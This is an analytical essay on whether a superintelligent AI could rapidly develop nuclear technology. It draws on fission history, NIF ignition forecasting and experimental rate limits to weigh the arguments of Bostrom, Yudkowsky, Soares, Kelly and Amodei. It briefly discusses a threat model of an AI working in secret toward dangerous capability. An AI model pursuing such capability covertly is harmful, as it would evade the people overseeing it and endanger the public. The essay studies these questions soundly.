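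In 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and colleagues reported that X-rays of up to about 90 keV from a dental machine had slightly increased the decay rate of a radioactive sample. The claim attracted a lot of attention because the equipment was so ordinary.

Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory and their collaborators repeated the test with a far more intense X-ray beam. In 2001 they reported no induced decay, with upper limits more than 100,000 times below the effect Collins's group had claimed. A second search at Argonne also found nothing. *Nuclear structure of 178Hf related to the spin-16, 31-year isomer* treats the early reports as refuted, but adds that nobody knows the lowest X-ray energy that would trigger the decay. That energy is 1.01 MeV for a similar isomer of tantalum-180 and is probably lower for hafnium.

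Collins's group published further positive results from the SPring-8 X-ray source in Japan, including a new gamma-ray line. *Experimental searches for rare alpha and beta decays* (2019) points out that the line's energy exceeds the combined energy of the isomer and the X-ray by about 1.5 keV, so absorbing the X-ray cannot account for it.

Theorists had good reasons to doubt the original claim, but they could not calculate every state of hafnium-178 well enough to exclude one that would make the claimed effect possible. An experiment with a stronger beam ruled out the effect at the X-ray energies it covered. Even if the effect had been real, using it would still have required the isomer, which accelerators and reactors produce only in tiny amounts.

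### Could an easy route have been overlooked?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins with the physicist Leo Szilard. In September 1933, Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom then imagines that there had been a very easy way to release the energy, such as sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He uses this scenario, which he calls "easy nukes", to ask whether civilisation could survive such a discovery.

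Bostrom says that we now know the glass, metal and battery would not work, but he does not discuss how we know, which matters for whether an AI could find something similar. We know mainly because a battery gives each electron about as much energy as a transistor does, and at that energy the nuclei of ordinary materials neither fuse nor change state at any significant rate. Even an unexplained enhancement by a factor of 10¹⁸ would raise a probability of 10⁻⁴³¹ only to 10⁻⁴¹³.

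Rutherford also had a sound energy argument. The beams of his day used far more energy than their few reactions released, and this is still true of the experiment in British Columbia. But he did not allow for a reaction that releases neutrons, which can enter other nuclei without being accelerated and cause further reactions. An argument from energy scales can rule out a particular way of reaching the nucleus, but it can rule out every way only if someone has thought of them all.

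The many arrangements of matter found in nature give some independent evidence about which ones can release nuclear energy. In one case, about two billion years ago, deposits of rich uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon sustained a chain reaction for long periods, with groundwater slowing the neutrons. This could not happen in natural ore today because most of the uranium-235 has since decayed. Industry has also run currents through every common metal for more than a century, and people would have noticed the heat or radiation from any process that released much nuclear energy. This record is reassuring about common materials in common arrangements, but it is much weaker evidence about an elaborate structure that has never occurred in nature or been built, which is what a superintelligence would presumably suggest.

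An overlooked route could follow from known physics. Muon-catalysed fusion did, and two people found it by thinking. The thorium isomer did too, but the known laws were of little use because nobody could calculate with them accurately enough. There may be more such routes, and an AI that is good at nuclear theory would be well placed to look for them. Any routes it found would probably resemble the known exceptions, which all need a rare isotope, a beam or a short-lived particle.

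The route could also depend on undiscovered physics. The energy argument would not apply then, because it holds only if the known forces are the only ones that matter. Experiments make it unlikely that a new force is strong enough to affect nuclei in everyday conditions, but they cannot exclude every possibility. Bostrom hypothesizes that some such dangerous discovery awaits, but he says this is an open question. An AI could not deduce an unknown force from the equations of the known ones. It would need an observation that those equations fail to explain, and then equipment to find out whether a new force or something more ordinary caused it. The first light attributed to thorium, for example, came from nitrogen in the air.

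## What measurement supplied in the history of nuclear technology

When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, he knew it would need nuclei that release at least two neutrons for every one they absorb, so that each reaction can set off more than one other. He could not work out from what was then known about nuclei which element did this, or whether any did. The first reactor started nine years later, and several times in those years physicists decided what to try next based on a single measured number.

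### Szilard's search for an element

His first candidate was beryllium. According to published atomic masses, a beryllium-9 nucleus weighed slightly more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could break into, so a passing neutron might be enough to split it. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and splitting beryllium-9 actually takes 1.6 MeV. In 1935 Hans Bethe helped find the mistake by checking the masses against energies that physicists had measured in nuclear reactions. A careful reasoner could therefore have ruled out beryllium from existing data.

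Szilard also suspected that indium released extra neutrons, because it became radioactive under neutron bombardment in a way nobody could explain. The cause turned out to be a nuclear isomer, and indium released no extra neutrons. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there seemed to be no need to maintain the patent. The next day a German journal received the paper that led to uranium as the right element.

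Szilard had mentioned uranium and thorium in a patent application in 1934, but only as examples of unstable elements. That year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and concluded that the radioactive products were new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack objected that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but she did not test the idea, and hardly anyone took it up.

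A better reasoner might have anticipated fission three years before chemists found it. In 1935 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker fitted the liquid-drop model to the measured masses of nuclei. With modern constants, the model gives a uranium nucleus about to split a surface energy of about 680 MeV and an electrical energy of about 970 MeV. Cutting the drop into two equal halves raises the surface energy by 26%, or 177 MeV, and lowers the electrical energy by 37%, or 360 MeV, for a net release of about 180 MeV. Anyone who had done this sum in 1935 would have had a strong reason to look for fission.

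However, the sum would not have completed Szilard's search. It gives an energy release of about 136 MeV for splitting lead, but slow neutrons do not split lead. A neutron can split a nucleus only if an energy barrier is overcome, and a chain reaction also requires each split to release enough neutrons.

### Fission and the neutron count

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin by chemical analysis. They were looking for radium among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons, and they added barium to carry it out of the solution, because the two elements behave alike chemically. In December 1938 they could not separate their "radium" from the barium by methods that worked for real radium. The product was itself barium, whose atoms have little more than half the mass of uranium atoms.

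Lise Meitner, their former colleague, had fled Germany that summer. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation over Christmas, using the liquid drop. A neutron makes the drop wobble until it narrows in the middle and divides, and electrical repulsion then drives the halves apart. The energy of two charges Z₁ and Z₂ at a distance d, in femtometres, is

E ≈ 1.44 × Z₁Z₂ / d MeV

For barium (56 protons) and krypton (36) with their centres 14 fm apart, the energy of their electrical repulsion is about 207 MeV. Meitner also estimated from known masses that the pieces would weigh less than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, which is equivalent to 188 MeV. Frisch saw the electrical pulses from the fragments in Copenhagen on 13 January. Once the chemists had their result, Meitner and Frisch took a few weeks to work out the mechanism and the energy by reasoning.

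Physicists also reasoned that fission should release neutrons, because heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons than medium-sized ones. A uranium nucleus that has absorbed a neutron contains 144 neutrons, while the most common isotopes of barium and krypton contain 130 together, leaving 14 over. Most of this surplus turns into protons by beta decay inside the fragments, and theorists could not predict how many neutrons would escape.

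In the spring of 1939, experimenters counted the neutrons that fission releases. In Paris, Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski obtained 3.5 ± 0.7 per fission. In New York, Szilard and Walter Zinn obtained about two. The modern figure for uranium-235 is 2.4. The exact number matters because uranium also absorbs many neutrons without splitting. In natural uranium, each slow neutron absorbed leads on average to only about 1.3 new ones. If fission released 1.8 neutrons instead of 2.4, that figure would be about 1.0, and no reactor could run on natural uranium, whatever its design.

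### Graphite and xenon

A reactor has so few neutrons to spare that it can lose only about a quarter of them to anything other than uranium. Some are unavoidably lost in the moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg reported a measurement implying that carbon absorbs neutrons nearly twice as strongly as it does. The German project decided against graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

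Impurities probably caused the error, although historians disagree about which ones and how much the result influenced the decision. Boron absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly as carbon, so five boron atoms in every million double the absorption. In the United States, Szilard suspected boron and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite, and Fermi's measurements on it were encouraging. Szilard could use his knowledge of chemistry to identify what might be wrong with a sample, but nobody could calculate how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons or deduce how much boron a particular block contained.

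Before building the first reactor, Fermi's team built about thirty test piles of uranium and graphite, each too small to sustain a reaction, and measured how the neutrons died away in them. These results let Fermi predict, to within about one layer of graphite, when the full-sized pile would become self-sustaining. The simple theory he used was accurate enough because he had measured its constants on the same materials.

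The next surprise came in September 1944, when the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, reached a power of several megawatts, then faded over some hours and shut down. It later recovered, then faded again. John Wheeler, who had worried that some product of fission might absorb neutrons, compared the timing with known half-lives and identified xenon-135 as the cause. Xenon-135 forms mainly from the decay of iodine-135 and has a half-life of about nine hours. Earlier, weaker reactors had made too little of it for anyone to notice.

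Physicists measure cross-sections in barns, where one barn is 100 square femtometres. A xenon-135 nucleus has a geometric area of about 1.2 barns, but its cross-section for absorbing slow neutrons is about 2.6 million barns. It is this large because xenon-136, the nucleus that forms, has a state only 0.08 eV above the energy that a motionless neutron would bring. The neutron's binding energy is about 8 MeV, so to predict the effect, a theorist would have had to calculate the state's energy to about one part in 100 million. As with thorium-229, no present theory can do this.

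Physicists worked out within days that xenon was the cause, but only after the reactor had run. The project recovered quickly because engineers at DuPont, which built the reactor, had insisted on about a third more fuel channels than the physicists' design required, though they had no particular problem in mind. Loading the extra channels with fuel supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon.

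### Where theory led

Niels Bohr realised early in 1939 that slow neutrons must be splitting the rare isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and not the common uranium-238. He and Wheeler published the full theory that September. A neutron brings its binding energy into the nucleus, and the nucleus splits easily if this exceeds the barrier. Neutrons bind more tightly in pairs. Uranium-235 has an odd number of neutrons, so a new one completes a pair and brings more energy:

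| Target nucleus | Energy a slow neutron brings | Barrier to fission | Do slow neutrons split it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 6.5 MeV | about 5.7 MeV | Yes |
| Uranium-238 | 4.8 MeV | about 6.3 MeV | Hardly ever |

These are modern values. Bohr and Wheeler's were rougher but led to the same answer. They took the binding energies from a formula fitted to measured masses, and set the barrier height from the energy at which faster neutrons begin to split ordinary uranium. In 1940 Alfred Nier separated minute samples of the isotopes, and John Dunning's group at Columbia University used them to confirm the prediction. Rough values were enough because the question had a yes-or-no answer and the two isotopes lie on opposite sides of the barrier by a clear margin. Reactor designers also needed the cross-section of uranium-235, which the theory could not supply.

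Bethe's *Energy Production in Stars*, also from 1939, went further beyond the reach of experiment. Bethe examined the reactions of protons with one light nucleus after another, and eliminated those that were far too slow or would have used up their fuel long ago. For bright stars, this left a cycle in which carbon absorbs four protons in turn, releases a helium nucleus and becomes carbon again. He used nuclear masses, cross-sections measured in laboratories at higher energies, tunnelling theory to extrapolate them to lower energies, and astronomers' estimates of conditions inside the Sun.

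In 1938 Bethe and Charles Critchfield calculated the rate of another reaction, in which two protons fuse into a deuteron. The reaction needs the weak force and is so slow that a proton in the Sun's core takes billions of years to fuse this way. No laboratory has measured the rate at the energies found there, and astrophysicists still use calculated values, which they trust to about 1%. Calculation has replaced an experiment that nobody can do, but the calculation involves only two nucleons and relies mainly on the measured strength of beta decay and the measured properties of the deuteron.

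Bethe wrongly concluded that the carbon cycle powers the Sun. It supplies only about 1% of the Sun's energy, and a chain that begins with the reaction of two protons supplies the rest. His nuclear physics was good, but a poor figure from another field led him to the wrong answer. He put the Sun's central temperature at nearly 20 million degrees, which was about a fifth too high. The cycle's rate rises with roughly the 17th power of the temperature, so an error of that size changes the rate more than twentyfold. In 2020 the Borexino detector in Italy recorded neutrinos from the cycle, which confirmed its small share.

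### Why reactor designers still use measured libraries

Reactor designers today have far better computers than Fermi did but depend on measurement just as much. They most need to know k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In a steady reactor k equals 1. It is proportional to the number of neutrons released per fission, so a 1% error in that number shifts the predicted k by 1%. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds or minutes after the fission, and a reactor responds slowly enough to control only while k exceeds 1 by less than about 0.65%. Control rods can correct for a wrong prediction of k, but the designer has to know how much correction to provide and how long the fuel will last.

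For most nuclei, cross-sections calculated from nuclear forces are far less accurate than this, for the same reason that theory could not predict xenon. Designers therefore use evaluated libraries. The best known are ENDF/B in the United States, JEFF in Europe and JENDL in Japan. An evaluator collects the often conflicting measurements of a reaction, judges their errors, and fits a nuclear model to them. The model fills the gaps between measured points, and the library records one recommended value at each energy, often with an uncertainty. An AI could do much of this work faster and perhaps better.

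The libraries themselves need testing, because small errors in thousands of cross-sections can add up. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency publishes descriptions of about 5,000 arrangements of nuclear material in which experimenters carefully established how close k was to 1. Evaluators calculate k for these benchmarks and recheck their data where the results differ from the experiments. But errors in one reaction can offset errors in another, so different libraries have given nearly the same k for a benchmark while disagreeing about individual cross-sections. A library with offsetting errors works well for reactors that resemble the benchmarks and less reliably for others.

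Some proposed reactors dissolve their fuel in molten chloride salt, so their designers need to know how often fast neutrons turn chlorine-35 into sulphur, a reaction that uses up neutrons. In 2019 experimenters at Berkeley reported cross-sections for this reaction that were several times lower than those in the American nuclear data library at some of the energies that matter. The lower values were good for the designs, but designers could not have discovered them by running their reactor codes on the old data. Software could improve a conventional reactor considerably with existing data, but a design that uses less familiar materials, or combines materials in a new way, is more likely to need new measurements.

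### Simulating fusion at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is the best-documented modern test of simulation in nuclear technology. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule a couple of millimetres wide. The rest of the capsule implodes and squeezes the deuterium and tritium inside until they fuse. Ignition means that the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered. Physicists know the fusion cross-sections well, but the behaviour of the laser light, the X-rays and the imploding material is hard to simulate.

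Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* explains that computer models extrapolated from an earlier laser, Nova, to 60 times the energy and predicted that 1.8 megajoules (MJ) would ignite the fuel. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* says that the planners set the first specifications aware that they did not fully understand ignition or know every material property. They scheduled experiments to remove the uncertainties, and installing and testing the equipment took about half of the campaign's three years.

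The campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition. A few months earlier, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) had summarised the views of outside experts. The best codes had predicted that the designs would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially, but the main measure of performance was a tenth of the value for a yield of 1 MJ. To match the observed implosions, modellers had to adjust the X-ray energy reaching the capsule by up to 60%. Better data on the capsule material later reduced this correction to about 20%. The reviewers concluded that the codes were "of limited utility in choosing the next set of experiments". In *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (Physics Today, 2012), an official of the agency that funds NIF admits that the campaign would have succeeded if the codes had been accurate.

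Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012), in *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, tried to find out what was missing. They simulated past shots using the measured roughness of each capsule, and tuned the simulated X-rays until the shock waves, implosion path and timing agreed with measurements. Most of the other observations then matched too, but the simulated neutron yields were still five to ten times too high. An AI that had only the matching observations would have had good reason to trust the code.

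Part of the answer was a plastic film, far thinner than a hair, that holds the capsule in place. NIF's staff call it the tent. Clark and colleagues had included it in their simulations, which showed only a very minor effect on the shape of the implosion. X-ray pictures of imploding capsules later revealed deep scars where the film had touched them. By 2016 Clark's group had a new set of simulations of a shot from March 2012, which Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, reproduce:

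| Flaws included in the simulation | Neutrons produced |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tent only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| All flaws, in two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| All flaws, in three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Measured | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The tent, once a minor effect, had become the largest single flaw. The physics of moving fluids had not changed, so a sufficiently detailed simulation could in principle have shown this in 2012. But a modeller with limited computing power has to choose which details to resolve, and the experiments showed which one deserved the effort. A much larger computer would help more here than with nuclear forces, but it would still need accurate data on materials at extreme pressures.

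### The forecast for December 2022

Confidence in NIF stayed low for years. In a 2016 government report quoted by the American Institute of Physics, the question was whether NIF could ignite in its existing configuration, "and not when". Experimenters meanwhile changed the laser pulse, replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones and made the capsules larger. In August 2021 a shot produced 1.35 MJ from 1.9 MJ of laser light. Attempts to repeat it produced less energy because slight differences in the capsules and the laser had large effects.

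These disappointing repeats supplied the data for a forecast. Kustowski and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate about 30,000 simulations of an imploding capsule, because the next step needed about a million runs and the full code was too slow. They used the network to work out which combinations of flaws, such as uneven X-rays or capsule material mixing into the fuel, could explain the measurements from the August 2021 shot and its repeats. This gave them a statistical picture of what tends to go wrong at NIF. They then adapted the network to a new design with a few dozen more simulations and applied the same spread of flaws to that design.

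The new design used a thicker capsule and 2.05 MJ of laser energy. On 5 December 2022 it released 3.15 MJ, the first ignition in a laboratory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that the forecasters had shown their result to the laboratory's leaders a few days before. The published figures for the probability of ignition differ:

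| Account | August 2021 shot | December 2022 shot |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Kustowski and colleagues | 7% | 48% |
| Paper in *Science* (August 2025) | not given here | 74% |

The last figure comes from Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, an interview with Kelli Humbird, one of the paper's co-authors. Gizmodo also reports that later changes to the model's physics raised its result from about 50% to about 70%. So the 74% figure appears to come from a revised model, and the forecast available before the shot was close to 50%. That forecast was still useful because the same method gave the previous design a much lower chance.

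One success is weak evidence about which figure was better. It favors a model that gave ignition a 74% chance over one that gave it 50% by a factor of only 0.74/0.50, or about 1.5. Humbird herself said in 2023 that one good prediction does not validate a model. Kustowski and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because the results of later shots with the same laser energy also fell within the range they had predicted.

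The forecast shows that deep learning can make good use of scarce measurements. But the model learned the likely flaws from shots of a similar design at the same facility, so nobody could have built it in 2009, before those shots. A model for a new kind of machine would have no comparable data to learn from.

Simulation has since led to at least one clear improvement. A Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), describes a change to the tungsten that capsule makers add to the diamond to shield the fuel from energetic X-rays. The tungsten used to sit in a layer with sharp edges. Simulations indicated that these edges made the layers unstable and helped capsule material mix with the fuel, so designers made the concentration rise and fall gradually. Two shots with the new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest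 comparable shot with an old one. The codes' predictions had misled planners in 2012, but after a decade of correction the codes were good enough for designers to use them to find a fault and a remedy.

Even a good design can give very different yields. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Achieving Fusion Ignition* lists a shot in February 2025 that yielded 5.0 MJ and one in April that yielded a record 8.6 MJ. According to the laboratory's annual report (2026), the second shot retested the same improved design, and the difference came from a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. These experiments are still far from a power source, since the lasers draw about 300 MJ of electricity per shot, as AIP notes.

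### What the Genesis Mission asks of AI

In November 2025 the US government began the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for research with universities and companies. The department runs Livermore and the other national laboratories, so it owns many of the country's largest scientific computers and much of its nuclear data. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts 26 published challenges, seven of them about nuclear weapons and national security. The mission also covers civilian subjects, including nuclear energy.

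Much of the nuclear work starts from measurements. The department plans to use AI to search its archive of old experiments, some of which survives only as handwritten notes, paper files and photographic film, and to combine it with new results. Another challenge is to build an automated system that schedules experiments, steers them while they run and analyses the output immediately. Livermore's forecasters similarly want a model that chooses the experiment it would learn most from, takes in the result and chooses again.

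AI may find corrections like Bethe's correction to the mass of helium without a new experiment, if the archive holds measurements that nobody has analysed properly. For simulations of unfamiliar conditions, the department is asking for faster experiments as well as better software. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that many people think of AI as an oracle that can tell them the truth, "and it can't".

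## How fast the missing experiments could be done

An AI building new nuclear technology would have to wait for some measurements that nobody has made. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they compare thinking faster to travelling faster on a shopping trip. If the trip takes two hours on horseback and an hour of choosing groceries, a car ten times as fast as the horse only cuts the total from three hours to an hour and twelve minutes. But they think the comparison overstates the problem, since a good enough reasoner can often shorten an experiment or do without it.

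*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that a superintelligence running on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, it would do a year of human thinking in 53 minutes, and 27 years' worth while waiting a day for an experimental result.

### Ways to avoid waiting

Sometimes existing data contain the answer, as observations of Mercury's orbit did for Einstein. When they don't, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AI could look for a quicker test that is about as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. It could test several things at once and accept data that are hard to interpret, because a fast thinker could interpret them quickly. It could build better equipment. For example, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one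 by one. It could also skip a test by building a device that works whichever of its best guesses is right.

Nuclear physicists already use some of these methods. At a pulsed neutron source, neutrons of many energies set off together and the fastest arrive first. By timing the arrivals, experimenters can measure a cross-section at thousands of energies in one run.

Engineers who develop reactor steels can test them faster with a beam of heavy ions. Over a reactor's life, neutrons knock each atom in some of its steel parts out of place many times. Reproducing this damage in a test reactor takes years, but an ion beam can do it in days. In 2014 Gary Was of the University of Michigan and colleagues showed that ions could reproduce much of the damage that a reactor had done to one steel. But the ions damage only a layer about a thousandth of a millimetre deep, which is too thin for the usual strength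 tests. The researchers also needed the reactor sample to check the ion beam's result.

A GPS test satellite launched in 1977 was built for more than one outcome. Its clock had a relativity correction that controllers could switch on. They ran the clock for about 20 days without the correction, found that it gained time at nearly the predicted rate, and then switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares also use GPS as an example, but they say, slightly inaccurately, that the satellites carried two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Preparing for both outcomes was easy because there were only two. The spare fuel channels at Hanford were a similar precaution, and they worked because extra fuel could compensate for almost any loss of neutrons. A laser for thorium-229 is harder to prepare in this way, because it has to match one wavelength out of an enormous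 range.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. They say it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and mapped most of the genome in its last two years with improved methods and machines. That was only 13% less time than planned, but later progress supports them better, because a machine can now read a person's genome in about a day. But sequencing is an unusually favourable case, because researchers can cut a genome into pieces and read them all at once, on machines that a laboratory can buy. Physicists searching for thorium-229's wavelength could not divide up the work so easily, because they used each measurement to decide where to look next.

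### Thinkism and the returns to intelligence

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, *Wired*'s founding executive editor Kevin Kelly argues against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls thinkism. He says nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything published about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet and collecting them takes "calendar time". He also argues that an AI could not produce working fusion in a day by studying every past fission experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

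This last claim is too strong. Bethe compared existing measurements and discovered that the accepted mass of helium was wrong, and a smarter physicist would presumably find more such errors. Kelly's argument from slow biology also does not apply directly to nuclei. A cell takes hours to divide and a person takes decades to age, but many nuclear reactions finish in less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. In nuclear physics, the delays come from building equipment and from waiting for some reactions that rarely happen.

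Kelly does expect AI to speed up science. In a shorter version of the essay, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that imagination and persistence matter as much as intelligence. That may be true of human scientists, but a superintelligence would presumably have plenty of both.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and intelligence likewise needs other things to work with, so he asks how much each increase in intelligence would achieve. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints set by people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

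Amodei uses particle physics as an example of missing data. Physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He expects most of these limits to weaken over time as an AI develops new tools and methods, though the laws of physics would remain.

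Amodei is much more optimistic about biology, and thinks more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries at least ten times as often. He notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, usually without much money, and that many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Some nuclear discoveries, such as fission, fit this pattern. An inexpensive experiment revealed fission, and a simple calculation could have suggested it three years earlier. Other nuclear discoveries depend on large machines, so Amodei's reasons for optimism do not apply to them.

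A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. In general, nobody can be, but that is not a reason to expect a shortcut within days.

### What happened when theorists planned a nanofactory

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal describes a real attempt to build machines from a theoretical design. In the early 2000s, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began working together to build objects from carbon, a few atoms at a time. They designed a tiny tool that would set a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go. In one set of simulations, a germanium version of the tool failed four times out of five and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in more advanced simulations.

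Only one experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. The theorists had spent years choosing the best tool for the diamond experiment, but the group gave up on diamond after ten months. To tell whether the tool had worked, it needed to see the individual atoms on the surface, and Moriarty said that only one team had ever managed this on diamond. His group switched to silicon, where it used a tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

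titotal concludes that practical delays would remain even for a very capable AI. Somebody has to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out what went wrong last time. Automated laboratories might remove many of these delays, but building them would be a large project in itself. One commenter replied that an AI working in secret might be quite willing to wait for months. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks delays would stop an AI altogether, but it gives up the claim that the AI would need only days.

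The LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board on a computer and expect it to work the first time because other people have already tested every component. Nanomachines have no such tested components. In this respect, a new reactor is much more like the circuit board than a femtoscale device is.

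Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote one of the replies, said that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to believe that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, and that some people had told him so. AlphaFold later did it without being superintelligent. He is right that the sceptics underestimated what computation could do with the available data. But he also describes AlphaFold as using statistical force on "an existing database of biological proteins", so it relied on the results of past experiments.

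### How little waiting a fast project can afford

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a programme takes time T, a fraction w of it is unavoidable waiting, and the rest speeds up by a factor s, the new duration is

T × [w + (1 − w) / s]

For a 30-year programme with thinking 10,000 times faster, this gives:

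| Share of the programme spent waiting | New duration |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 years |
| 20% | 6 years |
| 5% | 18 months |
| 1% | about 16 weeks |
| 0.1% | 12 days |
| 0.05% | about a week |

In the 5% case, the AI finishes all the thinking in a day and spends the remaining 18 months waiting for experiments. Thinking a million times faster, instead of 10,000 times, would save less than a day.

The 5% is an assumption, and it is the number people disagree about. Kelly would put it far higher. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would use its extra thinking to reduce it. To bring 18 months down to a week, the AI would have to cut the waiting time by a factor of about 90, by running fewer experiments or making them faster.

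Past projects do not give a reliable figure, because their records seldom separate necessary waiting from wasted time. After physicists inferred that thorium-229 had an isomer, it took 48 years to excite it with a laser. Much of that time was surely avoidable, since few groups were working on the problem and some followed false leads. But installing and testing equipment took about half of the National Ignition Campaign's three years. That work alone took about 18 months, or about 5% of 30 years, though a better-organised project might have done it faster.

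### Counting rare events

When experimenters count events that happen at random, the result varies by chance. If they expect N events, the typical variation is √N, so the relative error is

√N / N = 1 / √N

An error of 10% therefore requires 100 events, and an error of 1% requires 10,000. The rate at which events happen in a beam experiment is

rate = I × n × σ

where I is the number of particles in the beam per second, n is the number of target atoms per square centimetre and σ is the cross-section. More thinking can improve I, or suggest a beam energy at which σ is larger. It cannot make the events happen sooner under given conditions.

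*Towards the Discovery of New Elements* (Gates, Orford and colleagues, 2024) reports making livermorium (element 116) by firing titanium at plutonium with a cyclotron at Berkeley. About 6 × 10¹² titanium ions left the cyclotron each second, and each square centimetre of target held about 10¹⁸ plutonium atoms. With a cross-section of 0.5 picobarns, or 5 × 10⁻³⁷ square centimetres, the formula gives one livermorium atom about every four days. At that rate, measuring the cross-section to 10% would take over a year of continuous beam, and measuring it to 1% more than a century.

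The actual experiment was slower. In 22.1 days of beam, Gates and colleagues detected two atoms, which gave a cross-section of 0.44 picobarns with a range of 0.16 to 1.02. Theorists had predicted values from about 0.05 to 0.86, so the result counted against the lowest predictions but was too imprecise to distinguish among the others. At this rate, detecting 100 atoms would take about three years of beam. Earlier experimenters detected only three atoms of nihonium (element 113) in over 500 days of beam.

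Better analysis could not have extracted much more from the livermorium experiment. The separator was expected to deliver about 70% of the atoms to the detector, and the search was expected to identify about 95% of those. A perfect separator and search would therefore have caught only about 1.5 times as many atoms.

Better theory could do more by helping experimenters choose what to try. For one reaction that might make element 120, Gates and colleagues report that the predicted cross-sections differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and the predicted best beam energies by tens of MeV. An error of only a few MeV can greatly reduce the production rate, so choosing the right energy might save years. The predictions depend strongly on the masses of nuclei in this region, which nobody has measured.

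Most nuclear reactions are far more common than this. With the same beam and target, and no losses in the equipment, the time needed for a measurement would be:

| Cross-section | Events | Time for 10% error | Time for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 barn | 6 million a second | 17 microseconds | 1.7 milliseconds |
| 1 microbarn | 6 a second | 17 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 1 nanobarn | 22 an hour | 4.6 hours | 19 days |
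| 0.5 picobarns | 1 every four days | 13 months | 106 years |

Counting therefore rarely delays a measurement for a conventional reactor. Experimenters spend more time preparing samples and checking the target's thickness and the detector's efficiency. An AI could probably shorten that work a good deal. Counting limits the speed of research mainly for exotic nuclei, which a designer of new nuclear materials would most want to study. At the rate in the table, the cyclotron would take about 20 trillion years to produce a microgram of livermorium.

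### Better beams and more laboratories

Getting 100 atoms in a week would require about 55 times the rate in the table. The obvious way is to use a stronger beam, but that would heat the target more. The target is thinner than paper and rotates to spread the heat (Berkeley Lab, 2024). The titanium ions lose about 19 MeV each in crossing it, which at 6 × 10¹² ions a second deposits 18 watts of heat. A beam 55 times stronger would deposit about 1,000 watts. A better target design, perhaps with a much larger wheel, might withstand this.

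Making the target thicker is less useful. The ions slow down as they pass through the plutonium, and if they slow by more than a few MeV, they are less likely to fuse with the atoms further in.

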